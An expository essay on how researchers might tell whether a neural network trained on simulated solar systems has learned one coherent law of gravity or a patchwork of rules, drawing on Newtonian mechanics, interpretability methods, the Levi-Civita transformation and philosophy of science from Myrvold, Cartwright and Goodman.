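# Telling an unfamiliar but consistent physical law from a patchwork of rules in a neural network

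## The question, and the physics and methods needed to follow it

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Scientists now train such networks to predict the behavior of physical systems, from folding proteins to orbiting planets. They don't write a physical law into the weights, and they can't find one there just by looking at them. So even when a network predicts very well, we may not know whether it has learned the law behind its data.

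In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then extracted an unfamiliar formula for gravity from it, which they called "nonsensical". The network may hold one correct law in variables that physicists don't use, in which case the formula would make sense once somebody found the translation, meaning the map from the network's variables to the physicist's. Or it may hold many narrow rules instead of a single law, with each rule working for some solar systems. The extraction itself can also go wrong, so that the formula reflects the procedure more than the network, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

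A *context* is a system or setting in which a rule applies, such as one solar system. A *coherent law* is one rule that holds in every context within a stated range, where only a few constants with a fixed meaning change between contexts. These are called *context constants*. For example, the mass of the star differs between solar systems, but the law of gravity is the same in each. A *patchwork* is a collection of rules, each accurate in some contexts, with no shorter common rule behind them.

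Astronomy has had both a patchwork of rules and a single law. According to OpenStax's *Satellites and Kepler's Laws*, each heavenly body in Ptolemy's Earth-centred scheme tended to have its own rule, and astronomers could make the scheme steadily more accurate by adding circles. Newton replaced it with a single force. The Ptolemaic scheme is a useful warning because it became more accurate without revealing a common cause.

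A small calculation shows how a patchwork of rules can fit the systems a network was trained on and fail elsewhere. A planet on a circular orbit around a star as heavy as the Sun moves at 2π/√r astronomical units (AU) per year, where r is its distance from the star in AU and one AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. This speed is 6.28 at 1 AU and 3.14 at 4 AU. Suppose a network is trained on one solar system with all its planets close to 1 AU and another with all its planets close to 4 AU. The straight line v = 6.28 − 3.14(r − 1) fits the first system well, with an error under half a percent at 1.1 AU. The line v = 3.14 − 0.393(r − 4) fits the second as well. A network that switched between these two lines would score highly on both systems. But for a planet at 9 AU, the second line gives a speed of about 1.2 when the true value is 2.1, and the first line gives a negative speed.

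The difference matters because someone with good evidence of one law can apply it to a system that nobody has measured, after finding the few constants that belong to that system. A patchwork doesn't justify this, since the new system may fall between its rules or outside all of them. Kepler and Newton both predicted the planets' motion well, but Newton's formulas also covered cannonballs, the tides and the launching of satellites, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. In the same article, Keyon Vafa says, "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks." Even a coherent law has limits. Newton's gravity fails near black holes and leaves a small part of Mercury's motion unexplained.

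### How a planet moves

Two coordinates, x and y, fix a planet's position on the flat plane of its orbit. Velocity is the rate at which the position changes, in size and direction, and acceleration is the rate at which the velocity changes. A planet circling its star at a steady speed still accelerates, because the direction of its motion keeps turning toward the star. Newton's second law ties acceleration to force: F = ma, force equals mass times acceleration. His law of gravitation supplies the force:

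F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant of nature with the same value everywhere. At twice the distance the force is a quarter as strong.

Now write M for the star's mass and m for the planet's. The two laws together give ma = GMm/r². The planet's mass stands on both sides and cancels, which leaves

a = GM / r²

A planet ten times as heavy feels ten times the force and is ten times as hard to move, so it follows the same path. Strictly, this holds only for a planet so light that its star barely moves. In the solar systems that Vafa and colleagues simulated, the heaviest planets had a thousandth of the Sun's mass and the lightest stars had half the Sun's mass, so a planet's own mass would alter the acceleration by at most 0.2%. These orbits therefore carry information about the star's mass, through the product GM, but practically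 none about the planet's. Calculating the force on the planet, and not just its acceleration, requires the planet's mass, which has to come from another source.

Given GM and the planet's position and velocity at one moment, these equations fix the rest of the orbit, and ordinary arithmetic can trace it. An example in The Feynman Lectures on Physics' *Newton's Laws of Dynamics* sets GM to 1 and starts a planet at x = 0.5, y = 0, moving in the y direction at a speed of 1.63. The acceleration there is 1/0.5² = 4, toward the star. The calculation goes forward in steps of 0.1 time units and uses the velocity halfway through each step:

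- After one step the planet is at x = 0.480, y = 0.163. Its distance from the star is now 0.507, and its acceleration is −3.685 in the x direction and −1.250 in the y direction.
- After two steps it is at x = 0.423, y = 0.313.
- After about twenty steps it has gone halfway round the star.

Velocity need not appear in the calculation at all, because the last two positions already show how fast the planet is moving. The same scheme then becomes

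next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For the second step above, this gives x = 2 × 0.480 − 0.500 − 3.685 × 0.01 = 0.423, as before. If the time step is short enough, the only positions Newtonian prediction needs are the current one and the one before it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) call this property temporal locality in *From Kepler to Newton*.

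Some seventy years before Newton published his law, Johannes Kepler had described the same orbits without a correct account of the force. His three laws are these:

1. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, one of the two fixed points that define the ellipse.
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest when it is closest.
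3. The square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the semi-major axis, which is half the longest diameter of the ellipse.

For a circular orbit, Kepler's third law follows from Newton's laws. The acceleration on a circle, v²/r, equals the gravitational acceleration, GM/r², so v² = GM/r. The speed is also the circumference divided by the period, v = 2πr/T. Combining these gives T² = 4π²r³/(GM), or T² = r³/M in years, AU and solar masses. A planet at 4 AU takes eight years to orbit a star with the Sun's mass and four years to orbit a star four times as massive.

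The third law also gives a real example of a context constant. Within one system, the ratio r³/T² is the same for every orbiting body. OpenStax lists it as 3.35 × 10²⁴ km³ per year squared for Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and as between 3.19 × 10²¹ and 3.20 × 10²¹ for Jupiter's four large moons. Both values follow from one law, though someone who saw only the values might suspect two. They differ by a factor of about 1,050 because the Sun is about that many times heavier than Jupiter.

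Kepler's geometry and Newton's force law give two ways to compute an orbiting body's next position. One can fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it, or calculate the force at the present position and take a step. Liu and colleagues call the first method global and the second local. Both give the same answer on an undisturbed orbit, so the accuracy of a network's predictions there cannot show which method the network uses, if either.

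### What a transformer computes, and how researchers read it

The network in the orbit experiment is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence and, at each place in it, combines information from the earlier items to predict the next one. The items are called tokens and come from a fixed list. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For a moving object, researchers can divide the axis into numbered bins and replace each position with its bin number. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an object swinging back and forth becomes the sequence 6, 12, 17, 20, 21, 19. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to the correct next number. Force and mass appear nowhere in the task, and any internal method that produces the right bin earns the same reward.

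The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input, so two orbits around stars of different mass produce different activations. If the network's predictions depend on the star's mass, the activations must contain some information about it.

A *readout* is any procedure that extracts a quantity such as force from a trained network. The simplest kind is the *linear probe*. A researcher records the activations for many inputs for which some quantity is known, then looks for a weighted sum of the activations that reproduces the known values. Suppose one activation always equals the planet's distance plus the star's mass, and another equals the star's mass. Giving the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1 yields the distance. A common score for the fit is R², which is 1 for a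 perfect match and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

A linear probe has the great advantage of leaving the network unchanged, but both positive and negative results need careful interpretation. A probe can miss a quantity that is present in another form. For example, if the activations carry only 1/r, no weighted sum of them will give r exactly over a wide range of distances. A successful probe can also be ambiguous. Vafa and colleagues point out that researchers may be able to predict several different descriptions of the physical state from the same activations, and that the probe cannot show which one the network uses.

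*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network on a new task. For example, researchers might take a network that predicts positions, train it to output forces using some orbits labelled with the force at each point, and then test it on orbits without labels. This tests how well the network can use its earlier training on an unfamiliar problem. But fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the network that outputs forces is no longer exactly the one that predicted positions. If the forces are wrong, the original network may have contained nothing like a force, or the new training may have failed to use what was there.

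Either kind of readout yields numbers, and *symbolic regression* turns them into a formula. It automatically searches through expressions built from pieces such as addition, division, powers and sines for one that is short and fits the numbers well. Given forces of 12, 3 and 1.33 at distances 1, 2 and 3, a good search should return F = 12/r². But the search returns its best candidate even when the numbers follow no simple formula.

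Finally, *generalization* is a network's performance on cases outside its training examples. The usual test uses held-out data, which are examples of the same sort that were not used in training. This is a weak test for telling a law from a patchwork of rules, because a fine enough patchwork can handle new cases that closely resemble the training examples. Vafa and colleagues, for example, drew their stars from a range of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and their orbits from 0.3 to 42 AU. A star of 2.7 solar masses with a planet at 12 AU may never have come up in training, but it lies well inside those ranges, and with enough training systems it will have close neighbours on every side.

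A star of 20 solar masses lies outside the range, so testing the network on one should distinguish the two possibilities. The law a = GM/r² still works with the new value of M, but nothing ensures that rules fitted to lighter stars stay accurate. Success in such a test is strong evidence for a law. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network can fail for reasons unrelated to physics. In this experiment, for example, the coordinate bins stopped at 50 AU on each side of the origin, so the network could not report a planet 60 AU out along one axis, whatever law it had learned.

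## What makes a rule one law across many systems

The law of gravity can cover a star of 20 solar masses because its formula has a place for the star's mass, while everything else in the formula stays the same. The definition of a coherent law makes the same allowance. Write c for the context, x for the quantities that go into a rule and y for the quantity that comes out. A coherent law then has the form

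y = g(x, θ(c))

where g is the same function in every context of the stated range and θ(c) is a short list of context constants. For a light planet, x is its position relative to the star, y is its acceleration and θ is the single number GM. The function g divides that number by r² and points the result toward the star. A patchwork has the form

y = g_c(x)

where the function itself changes with the context, and no single g with a short list of constants gives the same outputs over the whole range.

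A law can be coherent and still be false. An example is the claim that planets everywhere accelerate in proportion to their distance from their star, with one constant per star. It is also possible for a patchwork of rules to be very accurate in the contexts it covers.

### Why constants may change but the form may not

If a constant has the same meaning in every system, one measurement is enough to find its value in a new one. Astronomers who time a single planet's orbit around a newly found star, and know the planet's distance from the star, can work out GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass. They can then use the law to predict the motion of any other planet there, and they can check GM, because a second planet has to yield the same value. They could do neither if the form of the law changed from system to system, because a thousand solar systems with unrelated force formulas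 would give no clue to the formula in the next one.

The notation makes the border between one law and a patchwork look sharper than it is, and no particular number of constants marks it. The two straight lines for orbital speed that fitted planets near 1 AU and near 4 AU, v = 6.28 − 3.14(r − 1) and v = 3.14 − 0.393(r − 4), both have the form v = A − B(r − C), so one could call them a single law with three constants per context. In the extreme case, θ(c) could be just a label, and g an instruction to look up rule 17 in context 17. This is why the list of constants has to be short and their meaning fixed. With n observations in a context and k constants to fit, only n − k observations remain to test the rule, and a flexible enough formula with as many constants as observations will fit anything.

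In both lines, the constants also satisfy B = A/(2C), and A²C is close to 39.5, because each line approximates the true speed, v = 2π/√r, near one distance. So the planets do obey a shorter rule, but a network that has stored only the two lines does not contain it. Whether the network has one law depends on its outputs over the whole range, not on whether the planets follow one.

Exponents raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the force follows k·r^λ. If λ is −2 in every solar system, it belongs to g, and only k is a context constant. If λ may differ between systems, the formula still has only two constants, but it now covers inverse-square gravity, a force equal at all distances, and the pull of a spring. Physicists would call these three laws. Anyone who claims to have found one law therefore has to say beforehand which numbers may vary and what each one stands for. Two formulas can also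 differ only in their variables, in which case a change of variables turns one into the other.

### Earth and Jupiter

One circular orbit cannot identify a force law. The planet stays at the same distance r from the star, so its orbit gives the force at only that distance, and any force law can match one value with the right constant. The Earth, at 1 AU with a period of one year, has an acceleration of 4π²r/T² = 39.5 AU per year squared. An inverse-square law with a constant of 39.5 gives this value, and so does a spring law, a = kr, with k = 39.5.

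Jupiter's average distance from the Sun is 5.203 AU and its period is 11.862 years. If we treat its orbit as a circle, its acceleration is 39.48 × 5.203 / 140.7 = 1.46. Each candidate law can match this too, with the constant in the last column:

| Force law | Constant for Earth | Constant for Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square, a = k/r² | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Inverse, a = k/r | 39.5 | 7.60 |
| Same at all distances, a = k | 39.5 | 1.46 |
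| Spring, a = kr | 39.5 | 0.28 |

Both planets orbit the same star, so a constant that describes the star should have the same value for both. Only the inverse-square law meets this condition. Its constant, 4π²r³/T², is 39.48 for the Earth and 39.52 for Jupiter, while the spring constant has to fall by a factor of 141 from the Earth to Jupiter. The 0.1% difference in the inverse-square constant arises because Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and makes the Sun move a little, so the exact formula contains the sum of the two masses.

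We can also fix each law's constant from the Earth alone and predict Jupiter's period. The inverse-square law gives 11.87 years. The spring law gives one year, because a force proportional to distance makes all circular orbits take the same time, as Newton showed in *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. He also showed that if the period grows as the nth power of the radius, the force falls as the radius to the power 2n − 1. For the Earth and Jupiter, n is 1.4997, so the force falls as the radius to the power 1.9994. Any two planets yield some exponent, so testing the law requires a third. For Mars, at 1.524 AU, the law gives a period of 1.88 years, which matches the observed value.

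This argument depends on the planets sharing a star. If each had been the only known planet of its own star, a defender of the spring law could have assigned a constant of 39.5 to one star and 0.28 to the other, and two circular orbits could not have refuted this. A second planet around either star could refute it, as could evidence that the stars had equal mass, if the constant was supposed to depend only on the star's mass. A noncircular orbit would also help.

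### One ellipse, two forces

The shape of an elliptical orbit does not by itself determine the force, even though the planet passes through a range of distances. Newton showed that the force needed to keep a body on an ellipse depends on where the force points. A force towards the centre of the ellipse must grow in proportion to distance, as a spring's pull does, while a force towards a focus must fall as the inverse square of distance. Nauenberg (2018), in *A simple derivation of the two force laws for elliptic orbits*, obtains both results by squashing a circle into an ellipse. He also describes how Robert Hooke, in 1685, drew an orbit as a series of impacts proportional to the distance from the centre, and the corners of that orbit lay on an ellipse.

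The star's position distinguishes the two laws. In an ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1 AU and an eccentricity of 0.5, each focus lies 0.5 AU from the centre. Under the inverse-square law, the star sits at one focus, so the planet's distance from it varies from 0.5 to 1.5 AU. The force on the planet is nine times as strong at the nearest point as at the farthest, and the planet moves three times as fast there. Under the spring law, the star sits at the centre, so both ends of the long axis are 1 AU away and the planet has the same speed at each.

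The timing of the motion distinguishes the two laws even when nobody can see the star. Newton proved that a body drawn toward a fixed centre sweeps out equal areas around it in equal times, and conversely that if a body sweeps out equal areas in equal times around a fixed point, the force on it points there. An astronomer can therefore try different points and see which one gives equal areas. On the same ellipse, an inverse-square planet spends 34% of its period in the half of the orbit nearer the star, while a planet under the spring law spends 50% in either half. At an eccentricity of 0.05, roughly Jupiter's, the 34% becomes 48%, so timing is a much weaker test for nearly circular orbits. An orbit-predicting network trains on data such as positions at equal time steps, which contain this timing information.

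### Why fewer constants can improve prediction

The choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's was harder, since both fitted the observed positions of the planets about equally well. Seen from the Earth, Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but at intervals it moves backward for a while, which astronomers call retrogression. In Ptolemy's system, Mars moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger circle, and each of the other planets has its own epicycle. In Copernicus's system, the Earth goes around the Sun, and Mars appears to move backward when the Earth overtakes it. The Earth's motion also explains the retrogressions of all the other planets.

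Copernicus needed extra circles to match the precision of Ptolemy's system, so simplicity may not explain why the Copernican system won. Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that both systems used over thirty circles and that the initial choice between them could only be a matter of taste. If Kuhn was right, a preference for one law over many rules might also be a matter of taste.

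Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, connect unity with prediction instead. Their argument begins with fitting curves to observations that contain errors. A family of curves with many adjustable constants can follow the errors as well as the real pattern, which makes its predictions of new data worse. Statisticians call this overfitting. Forster and Sober use a result that Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 to estimate how accurately a family will predict new data:

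estimated accuracy per observation = (log-likelihood − k) / N

Here N is the number of observations and k is the number of adjustable constants. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the family's best-fitting curve assigns to the data, so a better fit gives a higher value. Each extra constant lowers the total by one.

Suppose astronomers have many imperfect observations of five planets. A model with one shared value of GM has one adjustable constant, and a model with a separate value for each planet has five. If the planets share the constant, the four extra ones still raise the log-likelihood by 2 on average, because they fit errors in the observations. The penalty for the extra constants is 4, so the unified model scores 2 higher on average. If the planets' constants differ, each new observation tends to increase the advantage of separate values, while the penalty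 stays at 4. The observations can therefore favour either model, and the comparison doesn't assume that nature is simple. The same reasoning favours Copernicus's system to the extent that it uses one set of constants for the Earth's motion where Ptolemy's uses separate constants for each epicycle.

This reasoning helps less with simulated orbits. Myrvold points out that the weight Forster and Sober give to unity shrinks as observations become more numerous or more precise. With ten million positions, a thousand extra constants lower the estimated accuracy per position by only 0.0001. Simulated positions also contain almost no random error, so a patchwork has little noise to overfit. Akaike's estimate applies only to new data from the same source as the old, so it doesn't cover stars heavier than any in the training examples.

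### When one fact carries information about another

Myrvold gives a different reason to prefer a unified theory. He argues that a theory unifies two facts when it makes one informative about the other. Mars takes 1.88 years to go around the sky, and its retrogressions come 2.14 years apart. In a Copernican system, the first number fixes the second. The Earth completes one lap a year and Mars completes 1/1.88 of a lap, so the Earth gains a full lap, and Mars retrogresses again, after t years, where t − t/1.88 = 1 and so t = 2.14. In the simplest Ptolemaic system, the speed on the epicycle is independent of the speed on the larger circle, so the interval could have any value.

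To measure this, Myrvold uses probabilities as degrees of justified belief. The information that fact p gives about fact q is

I(q, p) = log₂ [ Pr(q given p) / Pr(q) ]

The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies the two facts, U, is the value of I when we assume h, minus its value when we don't. From Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, he derives

support for h from p and q together = support from p + support from q + U

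Suppose astronomers at first consider 64 values for the interval between Mars's retrogressions equally likely under either system. Once they know Mars's period, the Copernican system allows only one of those values, a gain of 6 bits of information, while the basic Ptolemaic system still allows all 64. If the two systems are otherwise equally well supported, the pair of measurements favours the Copernican one by a factor of 64. Jupiter and Saturn supply similar evidence.

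Ptolemy's actual system did give the right interval, because he kept the line from the centre of Mars's epicycle to Mars parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun, which ties the two motions together. Myrvold accepts that this version gains as much from the measurements as the Copernican one. But it is only one special case of the Ptolemaic idea, so it should have had a much lower probability before the measurements than the idea as a whole. If only one of the 64 possible intervals satisfies the extra condition, this version's starting probability is 64 times smaller, which cancels the gain. An astronomer could still reject Copernicus on other grounds, such as Ptolemy's argument that nobody on a moving Earth would ever see clouds drift eastward.

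A list of facts doesn't unify them, even though it entails each one. Once we assume the whole list, every fact is certain, so we can't learn anything more about one from another. The same is true of a theory whose constants are all fixed. To see whether a theory unifies the facts, we have to leave its constants open and ask how much we can learn about the other facts from one measurement. In the notation of the definition, this means comparing the form g with its rivals before fitting θ.

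Myrvold also compares a single power-law force on all the planets with a separate power law for each, which is a coherent law against a patchwork. Newton had shown that on a nearly circular orbit under a force k·r^λ, the point farthest from the Sun shifts with each revolution by

p = 360 × (1/√(λ + 3) − 1) degrees

If the force on a planet varies as distance to the power −2, the planet's farthest point from the sun doesn't shift, while an exponent of −2.1 shifts it 19.5 degrees per revolution. The planets' far points barely move, so the exponent must be very close to −2. If one law covers all the planets, we can also infer from this measurement on a single planet that the planets' periods grow as the 3/2 power of their distances from the sun, but if each planet has a separate law, we can infer nothing about the others. The separate laws might happen to have the same constants, but Myrvold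 argues that anyone who thinks they must can hardly call the laws distinct.

Myrvold's criterion still applies when the data are precise, because it doesn't depend on counting constants or on avoiding errors of observation. That makes it better suited to a network trained on simulated orbits. If the network uses one law, what it has learned about a star from one planet should also constrain its predictions for another planet around that star. Researchers can test for such links by changing one system at a time.

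### If nature itself is a patchwork

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright questions whether we should expect to find one law across many systems even in nature. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), she argues that a law can be true where scientists have tested it without being true everywhere. Her alternative is that nature is "governed in different domains by different systems of laws", with no systematic relation between them.

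Cartwright's main example, borrowed from Otto Neurath, is a thousand-dollar bill that the wind sweeps across a square in Vienna. Mechanics supplies the force of gravity on the bill but no adequate model of the wind. Most physicists would say that the wind must also act through forces, however complicated. She replies that this is an article of faith until somebody has a model that fits the situation and predicts the motion. She argues that aircraft don't settle the matter, because engineers build them to fit models that already work.

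Cartwright also describes light pulses that keep their shape over long distances in optical fibres. They are stable only because an effect that widens the pulse cancels one that narrows it, which requires a close match between fibre and laser. The first fibres and lasers that researchers tried happened to suit each other. Someone who had seen only those might have taken stable pulses for a general property of such fibres. Cartwright concedes that a more general theory of light and matter explains this case, so the example shows how easily a rule with a narrow range can look universal, but not that nature lacks universal laws.

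Peter Lipton, another philosopher of science, presents Cartwright's argument as one from repeated failure, since scientists have tried and failed to build precise models of many real situations. A complete set of universal laws could still exist, though perhaps nobody will ever know it. In *How the laws of physics still lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, Cartwright describes the issue as "a matter of how big an induction you want to make". Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends the opposite view, that all physical phenomena conform to fundamental laws. Success in laboratories and well-chosen systems is evidence for Hoefer's view, but much of that success comes from the situations that scientists find easiest to model.

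Simulated orbits avoid this dispute because the simulation uses the same equation for every solar system, so one law holds throughout the data, whatever is true of nature. If a network trained on those data has a patchwork of rules, the patchwork comes from the network or its training, not from the simulated world. Cartwright's point about range still applies to the network, whose rule may fail outside the range of its training examples.

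This reply can't be used with real measurements. If a network predicted a banknote's motion with one rule for still air and another for gusts, those rules alone would not show whether the network had missed a common law or whether no such law existed.

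## How a correct law can look wrong in unfamiliar variables

Two formulas that differ only in their variables can state the same law, but this is hard to see without knowing how the two sets of variables correspond. Let h be the translation from a network's variables, u, to the physicist's, x, so that x = h(u). A network that has learned the coherent law y = g(x, θ(c)), with one form g and a few context constants θ(c), then computes

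y = g(h(u), θ(c))

A correct law written in terms of u may look nothing like the textbook formula. If the network's output is in unfamiliar variables too, h has to translate it as well.

### One translation for every context

Suppose a network represents a planet's distance r by the number u = 1/r². Newton's law a = GM/r² then becomes a = GM·u, so the acceleration is proportional to u. A physicist who mistook u for the distance would conclude that the network had learned a spring law. Converting u back to distance with r = 1/√u corrects the mistake, and the same conversion works for every star.

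Suppose the network uses two laws, an inverse-square law in one solar system and a spring law in another. Someone could still write both as a = k·u by setting u = 1/r² in the first system and u = r in the second. This only moves the patchwork from the formula g into the translation h, which now differs between the systems. The same h must therefore apply in every context in the stated range. The translation may include its own constants, such as a unit of length for each system, but these count as context constants and fall under the same limits.

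Researchers can test for this by working out h from some solar systems, freezing it, and trying it on others.

### An orbit that becomes a spring

The mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita found a less obvious translation in the early twentieth century, which turns every closed orbit under inverse-square gravity into the motion of a weight on a spring. Waldvogel (2006), in *Quaternions and the perturbed Kepler problem*, derives it in three steps. Write the planet's position as a complex number z, with the star at zero, so that the distance r is the length of z. Newton's law is then

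d²z/dt² = −GM z/r³

The first step replaces the time t with a new time s, where dt = r ds. Let a prime mark a rate of change with respect to s. The velocity dz/dt becomes z′/r, and the acceleration becomes z″/r² − r′z′/r³. Putting this into Newton's law and multiplying by r³ gives

r z″ − r′z′ + GM z = 0

The second step replaces the position z with w, where z = w². Squaring a complex number squares its length and doubles its angle, so w has length √r and turns through half the planet's angle. It follows that z′ = 2ww′ and z″ = 2ww″ + 2w′². Since r = w·w̄, where w̄ is w with the sign of its imaginary part reversed, we also have r′ = w′w̄ + ww̄′. When we substitute all this, two terms cancel, and dividing by w leaves

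2r w″ + (GM − 2|w′|²) w = 0

The third step brings in the planet's energy per unit mass, E = ½v² − GM/r, which stays constant on an undisturbed orbit. In the new variables, ½v² is 2|w′|²/r, so the bracket equals −rE. Dividing by 2r gives

w″ = (E/2) w

On a closed orbit E is negative, so w accelerates toward the centre in proportion to its distance from the centre, like a weight on a spring. In *The laws of planetary motion, derived from those of a harmonic oscillator*, Horvathy (2014) reaches the same equation by starting from the spring and working toward the planet.

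The energy of an orbit is −GM divided by twice its semi-major axis, and the frequency of the spring is √(−E/2). With GM set to 1, two orbits around the same star look like this:

| Semi-major axis | Energy E | Equation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/2 | w″ = −w/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −1/8 | w″ = −w/16 | 1/4 |

A circular orbit of radius 4 confirms the second row. By Kepler's third law, the planet turns 1/8 of a radian per unit of t. Each unit of s lasts four units of t, so the planet turns 1/2 of a radian per unit of s, and w turns half as fast, at 1/4 of a radian per unit of s.

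An observer who saw w and s but not E would find a spring four times as stiff for the first planet as for the second because, as Horvathy stresses, the translation gives each orbit a different oscillator. The observer might reasonably report a different law for each planet, and neither would resemble gravity. Yet the translation and the equation are the same for both planets, and only the value of E, the planet's energy per unit mass, changes.

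This equation needs a different stiffness for each planet, as did the spring law that failed for the Earth and Jupiter, but here the stiffness can't be chosen freely to fit each orbit. We can calculate E, and from it the stiffness, using GM and the planet's position and speed at one moment, before watching the rest of the orbit. The stiffness times the semi-major axis is also GM/4 for every planet of a star. In the table, this product is 1/4 × 1 for the first planet and 1/16 × 4 for the second. The equation also holds all the way around any ellipse, whereas a spring law in ordinary variables fails on every noncircular orbit with the star at a focus.

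An observer could even avoid having a constant for each orbit by going back to the result of the second step, which can be written as

w″ = (2|w′|² − GM) w / (2|w|²)

This gives −w/4 and −w/16 for circular orbits of radius 1 and 4, as before, but its only constant is GM. So the number of context constants depends on which quantities the observer lets the formula use. A formula in w alone has one per orbit, while a formula in w and w′ has one per star.

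The new time variable, s, matters as much as the new coordinates. In ordinary time, a planet under an inverse-square law spends less than half its period in the half of its ellipse nearer the star, unlike a planet under a spring law. Measured in s, the inverse-square planet spends exactly half its period there, because s advances faster relative to ordinary time when the planet is close to the star. A test that separates the two laws in ordinary variables can therefore favour the spring law in the new variables.

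Levi-Civita's translation has limits. s runs at different rates for planets at different distances from the same star, so no single s works for the whole solar system, and Horvathy points out that s isn't a genuine time in the classical sense. If another body disturbs the orbit, the equation gains an extra term and E is no longer constant. Astronomers still find the translation useful because the equation stays well behaved when two bodies nearly collide, and because small disturbances are easier to calculate for a spring.

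### A translation that can match anything

The more freedom researchers have in choosing a translation, the less a match between a network and a law means. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this for *causal abstraction*, a way of deciding whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, meaning a procedure with definite intermediate steps.

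One task involves two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two inputs and translate the activations of one layer into new variables, one part of which should hold the result for the first pair. They copy that part from the second run into the first, translate back, and let the network finish. The network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. The score is the percentage of swaps for which the two outputs match.

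Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- There is some way to number the possible inputs one by one.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
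- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, this works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations. The translation can identify the input from that pattern and assign whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires, so it can perform the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

If a network trained on orbits predicted undisturbed orbits perfectly and met the other conditions, an unrestricted translation could match it equally well to Newton's step-by-step calculation, to the fitting of ellipses, or to a list of a thousand separate rules that gave the right answers. We therefore could not tell from a perfect match which of these the network had learned.

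The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With the most flexible translation, networks with random weights matched the algorithm for the paired objects on over 80% of swaps. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the model has to supply "Juana". Only the larger models they tested learned to do this, but flexible translations scored near-perfectly on models of every size before any training. In the largest model, linear translations, which only rotate the activations, came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model improved. This suggests that the linear translations reflected something the model had learned, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition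 formally.

A translation can be proved to exist and still be hard to find or useless for new inputs. The translation that Sutter and colleagues trained no longer worked when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences, as we'd expect of a translation fitted case by case.

Icard and colleagues build their reply on this point in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object counts as running any program. Icard and colleagues accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the translation would in principle let somebody control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. If a child solves the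 paired-objects task for shapes and faces with the obvious algorithm, we can expect the child to solve it for arrows too. A translation foreign to how a system works gives no reason to expect the system to succeed on new kinds of objects.

Researchers could instead allow only linear translations, as many do in practice. But that would exclude Levi-Civita's, since z = w² isn't linear. The restriction isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) presents experiments in which linear translations linked causally unrelated features of a network and so imitated the variable that the researchers were looking for.

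### Grue

A rule that translations must be simple has to specify a vocabulary, because a definition that is short in one vocabulary can be long in another. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an example about emeralds to show why the choice of vocabulary matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he called an object "grue" if it is green and is examined before a certain future time, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for an emerald first examined after that time.

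Whether a definition mentions a particular time depends on which words you start with, so Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" must join two rules under one name because its definition mentions one. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before that time and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as either examined before that time and grue, or not examined before then and bleen, which also mentions a time. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their form shows which words are suitable for prediction. Banning every concept that refers to a particular time would also exclude some that science can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the Big Bang, which cosmologists can write laws about.

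A similar trick works for planets. Let ρ equal r around stars of up to 5 solar masses and √r around heavier ones. The rule a = GM/ρ² then agrees with Newton's law for every star that Vafa and colleagues used in training, but not for a star of 20 solar masses. The rule is a single formula in ρ, and the translation between r and ρ is a single function as long as the star's mass is one of its inputs. So requiring one fixed h isn't enough by itself, because h can include a separate rule for heavy stars, or in the worst case for every system.

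Goodman's solution was to prefer words with more *entrenchment*, meaning those that people have relied on more often in past predictions. This favours "green" over "grue", and r over ρ. But he applied it only to hypotheses that conflict, and the spring law in w predicts the same orbits as Newton's law in z, so the two don't conflict. A network's internal variables may also have no history of human use, and we can't judge from that whether they are good.

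### Counting the bits

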